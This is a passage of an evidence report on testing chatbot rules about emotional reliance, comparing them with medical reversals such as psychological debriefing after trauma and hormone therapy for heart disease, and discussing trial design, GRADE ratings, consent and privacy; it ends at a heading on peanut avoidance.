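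The closest test of taking breaks used a much longer break than any reminder would produce. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person, but their general emotional state did not change. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations, but by then 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the one-day group had stopped answering. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers.

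Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some reported asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. OpenAI's taxonomy covers emotional attachment, so it would miss loneliness that arises because people no longer need to ask colleagues for help. Fang and colleagues similarly found that, among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones.

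The rule could hurt some users. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved as if for a lost friend. Kirk and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which 15.8% of the participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other models. A developer introducing the rule should therefore look separately at users who are already attached, because an average over all users could hide their distress.

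### Why user preference is a poor outcome

Asking users which replies they prefer is quick and inexpensive and could spare developers some of this difficulty, but the answers can favour the behaviour that the rule is meant to limit. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose the agreeable AI, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

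In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared users' and experts' views of supportive replies. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice, once by default, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Both personas were more soothing than the default. The friend more often endorsed the poster's view of who was to blame and suggested fewer other ways to see the situation, while the therapist did the opposite.

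Ninety-four members of the public then rated 90 of the replies. They found the friend and therapist personas about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). Even when asked to look for endorsement, they caught only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified. A developer relying on helpfulness ratings would see almost no difference between two personas that treat a user's grievance in opposite ways.

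The experts are an imperfect standard too, because they agreed with each other only modestly about endorsement (kappa 0.40). The public raters were reading replies to strangers, and someone in distress might notice more or less than they did. Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to anyone afterwards. Endorsement is also sometimes right, such as when a person really has been mistreated.

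Preferences also change with use. In the British trial, people at first rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the end the gap was 4 points. Developers who train models on reactions to single conversations would overestimate how much people continue to like warmth. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a human.

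Shi and colleagues also analysed data from the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial and found that preferences shifted from humans towards AI when conversations turned personal. In the original analysis, however, the group assigned to personal conversations had scored lower on emotional dependence. Whether personal conversations increase reliance therefore depends on the measure a developer picks, which is a good reason to choose it before seeing the results.

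### Replacing borrowed evidence with direct evidence

More than 40 years passed between the first no-suicide contracts and the trial that compared them with crisis response plans in soldiers. Research teams published the trials of ChatGPT use, warmth, agreeableness and two-week breaks within 20 months of one another. A developer could run such trials even faster because it already has the users. Kirk and colleagues had to use an open model to control warmth precisely, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT directly.

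The arithmetic is favourable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a two-group trial needs roughly this many people:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

Detecting a difference of 0.10, about the size of the fall in loneliness during the two-week break, requires 1,600 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.05 requires 6,400. If 1% of the 1.5 million users OpenAI would flag in a week agreed to take part, the trial would have 15,000 participants. Even if half of them dropped out, it could detect a difference of about 0.07, although the result could still be misleading if more people left one group than the other.

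In a hypothetical example, a GRADE panel might compare ChatGPT's current reply with an equally kind one that does not encourage the user to see other people. The population would be users who seem exclusively attached to the model, and the critical outcomes would be loneliness, wellbeing and distress caused by the reply, measured over several months. Evidence from the warmth trial would start at high certainty but would probably lose two levels for indirectness, because the participants came from the general population and the researchers changed the model's whole manner instead of one kind of reply. With low-certainty evidence, the panel could make only a conditional recommendation for the rule, but it could add a good practice statement that a model should never discourage someone from seeing friends.

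A trial of the rule itself among the users it concerns would remove most of that indirectness. OpenAI could then judge whether the reply works without relying on attachment theory or addiction research, though both would still help it choose what to test and which harms to look for.

### Consent, privacy and the company's interest

Diel and colleagues note that randomised trials are often not ethically feasible for research on harm. That applies to deliberately making people dependent, but it is a weaker objection to testing this rule, because nobody knows which of the two replies is better for the user, and both groups would still get crisis lines if they needed them. Kirk and colleagues did assign people to a model designed to seek a relationship, with informed consent, ethics committee approval and continuous monitoring.

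Companies routinely run A/B tests without asking each user, but a trial that measures loneliness and follows vulnerable people for months calls for explicit consent, and asking for consent affects who takes part. Zhao and colleagues enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. OpenAI could exclude fewer of these users by testing a change in replies, which is much easier for participants than giving up the product. It could tell participants that they may get one of several versions and explain the details at the end, so that knowing the purpose does not shape their answers.

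Privacy is harder to protect. Phang and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the conversations, and linked the results to users' survey answers through internal identifiers. The same method could supply data for a trial. But inviting only flagged users would reveal, perhaps to someone who shares their computer, that OpenAI considers them too attached to the chatbot. Inviting users at random would avoid that, but 10 million people would have to join to include 15,000 flagged ones. Inviting a mix of flagged and unflagged users would be a reasonable compromise.

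Three or four weeks is also too short to learn whether someone drifts away from their friends. A longer trial would outlast the model it began with, as newer models have already overtaken GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. OpenAI could keep each participant on the same version of the rule while it replaces the model. The trial would then measure the rule's effect across several models, which is more useful to policy writers.

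OpenAI has a financial interest in the answer, because a rule that works may lead people to use ChatGPT less, and evidence of harm could be used against the company in court. The MIT and OpenAI trial had 11 authors, four of whom worked for OpenAI. They published the unwelcome association between heavy use and loneliness, but a company can't be relied on to publish such findings every time. Outside researchers should register the outcomes they will measure in advance, hold the data and have the right to publish whatever they find. They should also ask participants about every chatbot they use, because an attached user who moves to a warmer chatbot would look like a success in ChatGPT's records.

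## Psychological debriefing after trauma

Researchers were already running trials on emotional reliance when OpenAI wrote its rule about it. By contrast, emergency services and employers used psychological debriefing for 13 years before anyone published a randomised trial of it. The trials then suggested that it did not work and might do harm.

### What happened in a session

Debriefing is a single meeting, usually within days of a traumatic event, in which a leader takes people through what happened and how they felt. Its main purpose is to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include flashbacks, nightmares and avoidance of reminders. Jeffrey Mitchell described the best-known version in 1983, for ambulance crews. Atle Dyregrov published a similar one in 1989, which Bisson (2000), in *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*,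 sets out in seven stages:

1. The leader explains the purpose and the rules.
2. Participants describe what happened and whether they had expected it.
3. They recall their thoughts, and what they saw, heard, touched, smelled and tasted.
4. They talk about their emotions during and since the event. This is usually the longest stage.
5. The leader tells them that their reactions are normal and describes symptoms that may follow.
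6. They discuss ways to cope and the support of family and friends.
7. The leader explains when and where to get more help.

The theory drew on several sources, including crisis counselling and the treatment of soldiers close to the front. On one view, people recover by facing a disturbing memory, and facing it early gives them less time to get into the habit of avoiding it. But Rachman, the psychologist who developed much of this view, had also warned in 1980 that very brief exposure to disturbing material could impede recovery, and a single debriefing session seems to carry that risk.

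### Why organisations adopted it

*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) lists the people who received debriefing, including police officers after shootings, jurors in murder trials, burns patients, rape victims and schoolchildren. Most could refuse, but bank employees in Britain and Australia and officers in some British police forces could not. Employers assumed that debriefing would prevent PTSD and might also protect them from being sued.

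Trauma specialists widely recommended debriefing, and emergency planners wrote it into standard protocols. Bisson, who had used it as an army psychiatrist, attributes its rise to anecdotes and a social desire to help rather than to research. Some specialists were calling for randomised trials by the mid-1990s, when debriefing was already routine in many places.

Anecdotes about debriefing were bound to be favourable, because most people recover from trauma without treatment. In one study that Bisson describes, 65% of assault victims had PTSD symptoms after a week and 15% after three months, although many dropped out during the study. Leaders who kept in touch with the people they debriefed would have seen most of them improve, whether or not the session had helped.

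### The trials

*A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing* (Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues, 1996) studied 106 people admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents. Half were offered an hour's debriefing, mostly within 48 hours. Four months later the debriefed group was no better off than the other half, and was worse on two parts of a symptom questionnaire.

Mayou and colleagues reassessed 61 of the patients three years after their accidents. In *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, they report that those who had been debriefed had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more trouble with everyday life. The difference in trauma symptoms was concentrated among patients who initially had the most severe intrusive memories and avoidance. Among these patients, only those who had not been debriefed recovered. But this subgroup had only 17 people, and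 the debriefed ones had worse injuries. Adjusting for injuries weakened the result but did not eliminate it.

The most alarming figures come from *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997), which found that 26% of debriefed patients had PTSD after 13 months, compared with 9% of the control group. But the debriefed patients started with worse burns and more distress. When Bisson adjusted for both in his thesis, the remaining difference in trauma symptoms could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.30). Bisson also admits that the person recruiting patients held the list of random allocations, so more distressed patients may have ended up in the debriefing group. He concludes that debriefing most likely had no effect either way.

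Rose and colleagues reviewed 15 trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. Most scored poorly for quality, and nine had data the reviewers could use in their calculations. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means PTSD was more common among people who had debriefing than among those who did not.

| Time since the trauma | Odds ratio for PTSD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
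| Up to 3 months | 0.58 | 0.10 to 3.26 |
| 3 to 6 months | 1.17 | 0.70 to 1.98 |
| 6 to 12 months | 0.93 | 0.35 to 2.46 |
| 13 months (burns trial only) | 2.51 | 1.24 to 5.09 |

The first three intervals are too wide to support firm conclusions. Symptom scores are more informative. One to four months after the trauma, debriefed people scored 0.11 standard deviations worse (confidence interval 0.10 better to 0.32 worse), so any benefit is probably small. The evidence that debriefing harms people is weaker than the evidence that it fails to help them, because the harm appears mainly in two trials with uneven groups. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. That seems right even if debriefing has no effect, because people should not be made to relive an assault without benefiting from it.

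### Satisfied participants

People who were debriefed mostly spoke well of it. In the burns trial, 52% of those who answered called it "definitely useful", but their opinions were unrelated to how they fared. In a small trial of debriefing after miscarriage, women rated its helpfulness 74 out of 100 on average, but four months later they had no fewer symptoms than the control group.

An Australian study of emergency and disaster workers after an earthquake suggests why people may find debriefing helpful even if it doesn't speed their recovery. About 80% of those who attended a debriefing found it helpful. Among workers who had faced the most danger, the debriefed group's average trauma score fell from 14.2 to 11.1 between six months and two years after the earthquake, while the average for those not debriefed fell from 11.8 to 5.9. The workers were not randomly assigned, so the study can't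 show that debriefing slowed anyone's recovery. But debriefed workers would have noticed only their own improvement, and could reasonably have credited the session.

The ratings may have accurately measured something else, such as whether the leader was kind and listened well. But the harm could be seen only by comparing participants with people who had no session, so the ratings could not show it. Users' preferences between chatbot replies have the same limitation. Rose and colleagues warn against substituting satisfaction for evidence, especially when the need is clear and the treatment looks sensible.

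### How talking could do harm

The leading explanation is that a single session may bring back the memory and end before the distress has had time to fade. Therapists who treat established PTSD often use repeated exposure, in which patients return to the memory until it becomes less distressing.

Mayou and colleagues suggest that debriefing led some patients to dwell on the accident instead of putting it behind them. Rose and colleagues add that trying to forget may be healthy for some people, that a list of likely symptoms may lead people to expect them, and that going over the event may be worse for someone who is ashamed of it.

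Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in a Dutch trial, *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*. They randomly assigned 236 survivors to a session about their emotions, a session of information about trauma, or no session. The groups did equally well overall, but among people who were already highly agitated, those in the emotional sessions had more PTSD symptoms after six weeks than those who had no session. This fits the exposure explanation and resembles the result for the most troubled road accident patients. Both are subgroup findings, which often turn out to be due to chance, so the exposure explanation remains a plausible guess.

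### Did the trials test the wrong people?

Defenders of debriefing reply that Mitchell and Dyregrov designed it for teams of rescue workers. Their sessions lasted at least two or three hours and had a clear structure, and Mitchell later argued that debriefing should be only one part of a larger programme. The trials mostly debriefed injured individuals for an hour or less. In the burns trial, some leaders were nurses whose only psychiatric training came from their basic nursing course.

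In GRADE's terms, this is a claim about indirectness, and it is partly correct. A paramedic, unlike a burns patient, expects to see terrible things and can compare reactions with colleagues who were there. Mayou and colleagues say their findings do not extend to groups. A panel deciding about ambulance crews should therefore be less certain that debriefing is harmful, but it would still need some evidence that debriefing helps these crews.

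The argument also counts against much of what organisations did. If results from individuals are weak evidence about teams, then experience with teams was a poor reason to debrief burns patients and rape victims. The trials were fairly direct evidence about people like these.

Trials of group debriefing have not shown a benefit either. Rose and colleagues describe the largest, drawing on the researchers' early report. The researchers randomly assigned 1,050 soldiers on a peacekeeping mission, in groups, to debriefing, stress education or neither. Trained professionals led the sessions, and the researchers found no differences in behavioural outcomes. *A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing* describes a much weaker test, in which 64 students watched a distressing video of a road accident. Half were then debriefed, while the other half chatted over tea and biscuits. A month later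 there was no significant difference in their symptoms. These results give no reason to think debriefing protects teams, though its defenders may be right that it does not harm them.

### What guidelines recommend now

NICE's advice against debriefing became stricter over time. In 2005 it advised that brief single sessions focused on the trauma "should not be routine practice", according to PTSD UK's *NICE guidelines in the UK for PTSD*. In *Post-traumatic stress disorder* (2018), NICE tells professionals not to offer psychologically focused debriefing at all. In April 2025, NICE reviewed the guideline and found no new evidence that affected it.

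The advice against debriefing does not apply to talking about trauma in general. For adults with acute stress disorder or clinically important symptoms in the first month after trauma, NICE recommends trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, which includes working through the memory. Unlike debriefing, this therapy involves a trained therapist working over a course of sessions with people who already have significant symptoms. For milder symptoms, NICE suggests monitoring the person and arranging a follow-up within a month.

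WHO also advises against debriefing and recommends support based on "psychological first aid". Both recommendations date from a 2012 guideline, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. Psychological first aid is practical and social support tailored to the person, with referral to a professional if necessary. The helper listens if the person wants to talk about the event but does not lead them through it.

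Psychological first aid had little evidence behind it when it began to replace debriefing. Rose and colleagues suggested it as a possible alternative and said it still needed evaluation. The argument for it was mostly that it leaves out the part of debriefing that seemed most likely to do harm. That argument is reasonable, but so were some of the arguments for debriefing. Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, reviewed more intensive programmes. They found low-certainty evidence of some benefits and concluded that these programmes could not be recommended for everyone exposed to trauma either.

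### A user who was assaulted hours ago

A user might tell a chatbot that a stranger attacked them on the way home a few hours ago and that they can't stop shaking.

A behaviour policy based on expert advice from the early 1990s would probably have required the model to debrief a user who had been attacked. The model would ask the user to describe the attack from the beginning, including what they had thought, heard and smelled, and which moment was worst. It would then tell them that their reactions were normal, list symptoms to expect and encourage them to talk to friends. Clinicians who believed in debriefing would have rated this reply highly, and many users would have been grateful for it. In a test of compliance with the policy, the model would have lost marks for letting the user change the subject.

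Current guidance supports a different reply. The model would first ask whether the user is safe and whether they are hurt, and help them get medical care, which can be urgent after a sexual assault. It would offer practical help, such as working out whom to call or how to report the attack. If the user wanted to describe what happened, it would listen without pressing for details. It could say that shaking is common and that most people recover. It could also suggest seeing a doctor if the user is still struggling in a few weeks, or sooner if the symptoms are severe.

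A short rule could easily miss this distinction. Telling a model to "encourage users to express their feelings" leads it back towards debriefing. The rule "do not discuss traumatic events" would prevent people from talking when they want to, and none of these trials supports doing that. A model that ends every reply with a question might also draw out the whole story detail by detail, even if nobody planned a debriefing.

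Suppose a GRADE panel compared a model that leads users through a recent trauma with one that lets them decide how much to say. The critical outcome would be PTSD symptoms some months later. The panel would start the evidence from the debriefing trials at high certainty, then lower it one level for risk of bias and another for indirectness, because humans led the sessions and the control groups usually had no supportive conversation. In one respect the trials apply better to chatbots than to rescue teams, because a chatbot user, like the trial participants, is alone, unprepared and directly affected. With low certainty, the panel could conditionally recommend against leading the user through the event. It could add a good practice statement that the model should check whether the user is safe.

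In 1995, the same panel would have had almost nothing but uncontrolled studies and expert opinion. It could not have foreseen the burns trial, but it would have rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and had no good grounds for making debriefing compulsory.

Of the steps in current guidance, chatbots are least equipped to provide follow-up, because most wait for the user to write first. A developer could offer users a check-in message a month later, with a short questionnaire about symptoms and a link to local services. The questionnaire could also measure outcomes in a randomised trial of the two replies.

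## Hormone therapy and how often medical advice is reversed

Debriefing might be unrepresentative. If doctors rarely have to abandon an established practice, AI developers can borrow from medicine without much worry, even though this one therapy failed. The best-known estimates of how often established practices are reversed come from two surveys of medical journals.

### Counting reversals

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covers trials published in JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. It counts a trial as a reversal if the trial found that a practice doctors already used outside research was no better than an older or simpler alternative, whether or not doctors then stopped using it. Of 3,017 trials, 396 were reversals. One tested wearable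 activity trackers in people on a weight-loss programme. After two years, people with trackers had lost 3.5 kg and those without had lost 5.9 kg.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) had earlier found 146 reversals in a review of the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010. The percentages depend heavily on the denominator.

| Survey | Share of all studies of medical practices | Share of studies that tested an established practice |
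|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 of 1,344 (11%) | 146 of 363 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 of 3,017 (13%) | 396 of 1,644 (24%) |

The rates in the middle column are low partly because many of the studies tested new treatments, and a study of a new treatment cannot reverse an existing practice. The 40% covers only tests of what doctors were already doing. In the same decade, 138 articles confirmed an established practice, about as many as reversed one.

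The 24% is this report's own calculation from the later survey's figures. It may be lower than 40% because Herrera-Perez and colleagues defined "established" broadly, to include practices that only some doctors had adopted. More than half of the trials they reviewed tested an established practice, compared with 27% of the articles in the earlier survey.

Researchers tend to test the practices they doubt, so neither 13% nor 40% is the chance that a given practice is wrong. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work. If researchers test 50 of those 100 and 75 of the other 900, 40% of their trials will end in a reversal, although only 10% of the practices are useless. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. Reversal rates can also understate the share of practices that don't work in a field where practitioners are so confident that nobody runs a trial, as happened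 for years with debriefing.

Some of the reversals may also be mistaken. One of the 396 comes from a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, where deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower with screening. The confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the trial did not confirm a benefit but did not rule out a large one. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their list against systematic reviews, which confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive about 109. They found no review for the other 78.

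Counting guidelines instead of trials gives a much lower figure. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive editions of guidelines on 129 topics and found 11 reversals. Each guideline contains many recommendations, so societies reversed only a very small share of them. But the study counted only advice that a society contradicted without replacing it, and a guideline panel can't reverse advice that nobody has tested.

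These surveys show that doctors' long use of a practice is poor evidence that it works, though a developer can't use them to estimate how likely a particular borrowed practice is to fail.

### Hormones for the heart

Menopausal hormone therapy replaces some of the hormones that the ovaries stop making. Most women who take it need estrogen with a progestin, because estrogen alone can cause cancer in the lining of the uterus. Women who have had a hysterectomy can take estrogen alone. Both sides of the later dispute agreed that the therapy relieves hot flashes and prevents bone loss. The reversal concerned its use by healthy women, over years, to prevent heart disease.

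Hormone therapy once looked like a good way to prevent coronary heart disease. Observational studies suggested that women on hormones had 40% to 50% less of it than other women. A 1998 meta-analysis described in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* found a reduction of 30% for estrogen alone and 34% for the combination. Hormones also improved cholesterol levels, and experiments on other primates also suggested a benefit.

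American prescriptions for hormone therapy rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. According to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), more than one in four American women took hormones in the 1990s, on the assumption that they would also reduce heart disease and dementia. Practice guidelines recommended them for preventing heart disease until 2002, according to the Women's Health Initiative's *WHI response to FDA Expert Panel on MHT use* (2025). Yao and colleagues cite this episode as an example of how confident advice based on low-quality evidence can do harm.

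The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested the idea in a randomised trial. It assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either a daily tablet of estrogen and progestin or a placebo. The trial was planned to last 8.5 years, but the investigators stopped it after an average of 5.2, mainly because breast cancer was more common among the women on hormones. The table gives the results reported in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002). A hazard ratio of 1.29 means the event happened at a 29% higher rate among women on hormones.

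| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Placebo, per 10,000 women a year | Hormones, per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) | 30 | 37 |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) | 21 | 29 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39 to 3.25) | 8 | 16 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00 to 1.59) | 30 | 38 |
| Bowel cancer | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.92) | 16 | 10 |
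| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45 to 0.98) | 15 | 10 |
| Death from any cause | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.18) | 53 | 52 |

The absolute effects sound much less alarming than the relative ones. The risk of a clot in the lung doubled, which meant 8 more clots per 10,000 women a year. On an index that combined the main benefits and harms, hormones caused 19 more events per 10,000 women a year, or roughly one for every 100 women over the length of the trial. That is a small risk for a woman who badly needs the treatment, but it matters more for healthy women, who were taking the tablets to avoid illness.

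As with debriefing, the evidence that hormones did not help the heart is stronger than the evidence that they harmed it. The investigators also calculated wider confidence intervals to allow for the many outcomes and repeated checks, and the interval for heart disease was 0.85 to 1.97. That range includes no effect but excludes anything close to a 40% reduction. When the Women's Health Initiative later completed its follow-up of the treatment period, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant, but the increase in breast cancer had become significant.

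Poor adherence doesn't explain the lack of benefit. About 42% of the hormone group stopped their tablets at some point, but when the investigators counted only the time that women were taking them properly, the hazard ratio for heart disease rose to 1.51. The tablets lowered LDL cholesterol (the harmful kind) by 12.7% relative to placebo, so, as with the arrhythmia drugs, treatment improved a surrogate outcome without improving patients' health.

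### Healthy users

*Coronary Artery Disease in Women* explains that women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier, exercise more and see doctors more often than women who didn't. These traits are all associated with less heart disease. Researchers who compare users with non-users can therefore mistake the effects of these differences for the effects of the drug, an error called healthy-user bias.

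An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose hormones have no effect on heart attack risk. Suppose also that each year 10 in every 10,000 women with healthy habits have a heart attack, compared with 50 in every 10,000 other women, and that 80% of hormone users have healthy habits, compared with 40% of non-users.

- Users: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 heart attacks per 10,000
- Non-users: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34 heart attacks per 10,000

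Users would have 47% fewer heart attacks even though the drug had no effect. Adjustment would remove only the differences researchers had measured.

The example works only if the two groups differ greatly, and healthy-user bias was probably not the only problem. *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* points out that the observational studies started with women who were already taking hormones. In the first year of the trial, there were 43 cases of heart disease on hormones and 23 on placebo, and the relative risk was higher only in the fifth year. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones, and then died or stopped taking them, would often have been missing from the current users when an observational study began. When researchers on the Women's Health Initiative's own observational study accounted for how long women had been on hormones, their results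 for heart disease agreed with the trial's.

The original error therefore came from study design. The studies covered the right women, drugs and outcome, but compared groups that were not alike. A GRADE panel could have seen this weakness in advance. In this report's own illustration, the observational evidence would start at low certainty. It could not move up a level for a large effect, because the pooled risk reduction was about a third and GRADE requires at least a half. Healthy-user bias would then lower the certainty to very low, and strong advice to take hormones for prevention would not have met any of GRADE's exceptions for making strong recommendations on such evidence.

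AI developers could make both mistakes with their own usage data. Comparing people who click on a helpline banner with people who ignore it risks a version of healthy-user bias. A survey of people who have used a companion chatbot for a year leaves out everyone who felt worse after a month and quit. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* recommends including only people who are just starting a treatment, which developers can easily do because they know when each account was opened. That would include the people who later quit, but it wouldn't remove healthy-user bias, for which randomisation is the better remedy.

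### Whom the trial was about

After the 2002 results, prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, including those who had recently reached menopause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on all estrogen drugs. Many doctors came to think this was a mistake too.

Critics of the trial accepted its randomisation but objected that the women in it were 63 on average, more than a decade past the usual age of menopause, and took a formulation that has since become uncommon. In GRADE's terms, the trial was indirect evidence about a 51-year-old using a hormone patch. The investigators were also testing whether hormones prevent chronic disease, while most women who ask for hormones at 51 want to sleep through the night.

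In 2002 the investigators argued that their results probably applied to healthy women throughout the age range, because they found no noteworthy differences by age in the effects on heart disease, stroke or clots. Later subgroup analyses suggested that women closer to menopause might face a different risk, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*. This led to the "timing hypothesis" that hormones are safer for the heart, or even good for it, if a woman starts them early. The trial included too few cases of heart disease among younger women to test this conclusively. Only a third of the participants were in their fifties, and women of that age have fewer heart attacks than older women, so they probably account for fewer than 95 of the 286 cases.

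A doctor can justify prescribing hormones to younger women without relying on the timing hypothesis. If a woman's yearly risk of heart disease is 10 in 10,000, a 29% increase adds only about 3 cases per 10,000 women each year. She might accept that risk for relief from severe hot flashes. A relative increase in harm that rules out a drug for prevention can therefore be acceptable when the drug is used to treat symptoms.

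### The FDA changes its warning

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in November 2025 that the FDA would begin removing boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone therapy labels. The boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining would stay on estrogen-only products that act on the whole body. New labels for these products and for combination products would recommend starting before the age of 60 or within ten years of menopause. The FDA has since approved label changes for a first group of six products. It approved changes for three patches on October 30, 2026, and these still carry warnings about heart disease and breast cancer elsewhere on their labels (EconoTimes, *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*, 2026).

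The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists welcomed the decision. It had long wanted the warning removed from low-dose vaginal estrogen, according to AJMC (2025). Its president told ABC News (2025) that estrogen that acts on the whole body is still "not without risk". The Women's Health Initiative takes no position on the warning.

Critics objected to how the FDA reached its decision. The agency had held an expert panel and invited public comments, but the consumer group Public Citizen had asked for a formal committee of independent advisers and a rigorous review of all the evidence. Rebecca Thurston, who studies women's health at the University of Pittsburgh, told ABC 17 News that the FDA had departed from its usual process.

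HHS also went beyond the argument about indirectness by saying that women who start early may reduce their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50% and their risk of Alzheimer's disease by 35%. ABC 17 News traced the cardiovascular claim to decades-old research reviews. *Vintage Data, Modern Misinformation*, an article in the newsletter The Vajenda, lists among the FDA's sources a 34-year-old review of mostly observational studies. Evidence of that kind misled doctors before 2002. HHS also described the trial's increase in breast cancer as statistically non-significant, which was true of the first report but not of the complete follow-up.

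If the trial provides little information about younger women, it is weak evidence that hormones harm their hearts, but it doesn't follow that hormones protect them. *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reports on a long-term study, presented in November 2026, that found no increase in heart attacks, strokes, clots or deaths among women aged 45 to 59 on hormone therapy. That finding supports a milder warning, but it doesn't show a 50% reduction. *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (Ungar, 2026) describes a growing consensus that doctors should treat menopause symptoms rather than expect women to endure them, which is a separate matter from prevention.

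A GRADE panel could answer these questions separately (this is again the report's own illustration). It could conditionally recommend offering hormones to a woman of 51 with severe hot flashes, because the relief is well established and women will differ in how they weigh a small risk. It could strongly recommend against hormones for preventing heart disease, because the benefit is uncertain and the trial showed convincingly that the tablets cause clots. GRADE accepts that combination as grounds for a strong recommendation. If the panel were considering patches instead of tablets, it would have to lower its rating of the evidence on clots.

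The boxed warning covered every estrogen product and every reason for taking one. A developer could repeat that error by basing a rule for all users on a good trial in one group. For example, if a trial found that a warm companion chatbot made isolated adults lonelier, that would be little evidence of how it affects somebody who uses it to practise Spanish.

### Whether weak evidence predicts reversal

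GRADE discourages strong recommendations on weak evidence partly because they seem more likely to turn out wrong. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) checked this in American cardiology. They compared 619 recommendations of the strongest class, from 11 guidelines, with the next edition of each guideline. Panels had kept 80% of them, weakened or reversed 9% and dropped 11%.

| Evidence behind the strong recommendation | Kept in the next edition | 95% confidence interval |
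|---|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% | 83.2% to 95.3% |
| One randomised trial, or observational studies | 81.0% | 74.8% to 86.3% |
| Opinion | 73.7% | 65.8% to 80.5% |

Neuman and colleagues found, after adjusting for differences between guidelines, that recommendations based on opinion had about three times the odds of being weakened, reversed or dropped as those based on several trials. The odds were about as high for recommendations based on one trial or on observational studies.

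*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) followed 150 Cochrane reviews that gained new data. When reviewers had rated the certainty as high, the direction and statistical significance of the result stayed the same in 27 of 29 updates (93%). The figures were 76% for moderate certainty, 65% for low and 75% for very low. GRADE's top rating therefore seems to identify results that are unlikely to change. The lower three ratings hardly differ in stability, possibly because a small, inconclusive review often remains inconclusive after another small trial, which counts as stable.

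Advice based on randomised trials can also be reversed. Four of the 11 reversals that Gholami and colleagues found were of recommendations originally based on such trials. For instance, a 2010 American guideline suggested the drug pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis because fewer patients who took it had died in one trial. By 2018 there were nine more trials, and the new edition stated that the evidence did not support using the drug.

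Developers who rely on clinicians' judgement should probably expect to revise more of their rules than developers who can cite several trials. The cardiology figures may make recommendations based on opinion look more reliable than they are, because panels can keep a recommendation for decades if nobody tests it. For the same reason, a rule about suicidal or delusional users does not become more credible by going unchanged for three years unless someone has checked what happened to the users.

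## Peanut avoidance and infant sleeping position

Experts wrongly told parents to keep peanuts from infants when there was little evidence either way, and wrongly kept telling them to lay infants on their fronts after studies had linked this to sudden death. Such advice can seem too harmless to need much evidence, whereas the need for trials is easier to see with treatments such as debriefing and hormone therapy.

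### A precaution against peanut allergy

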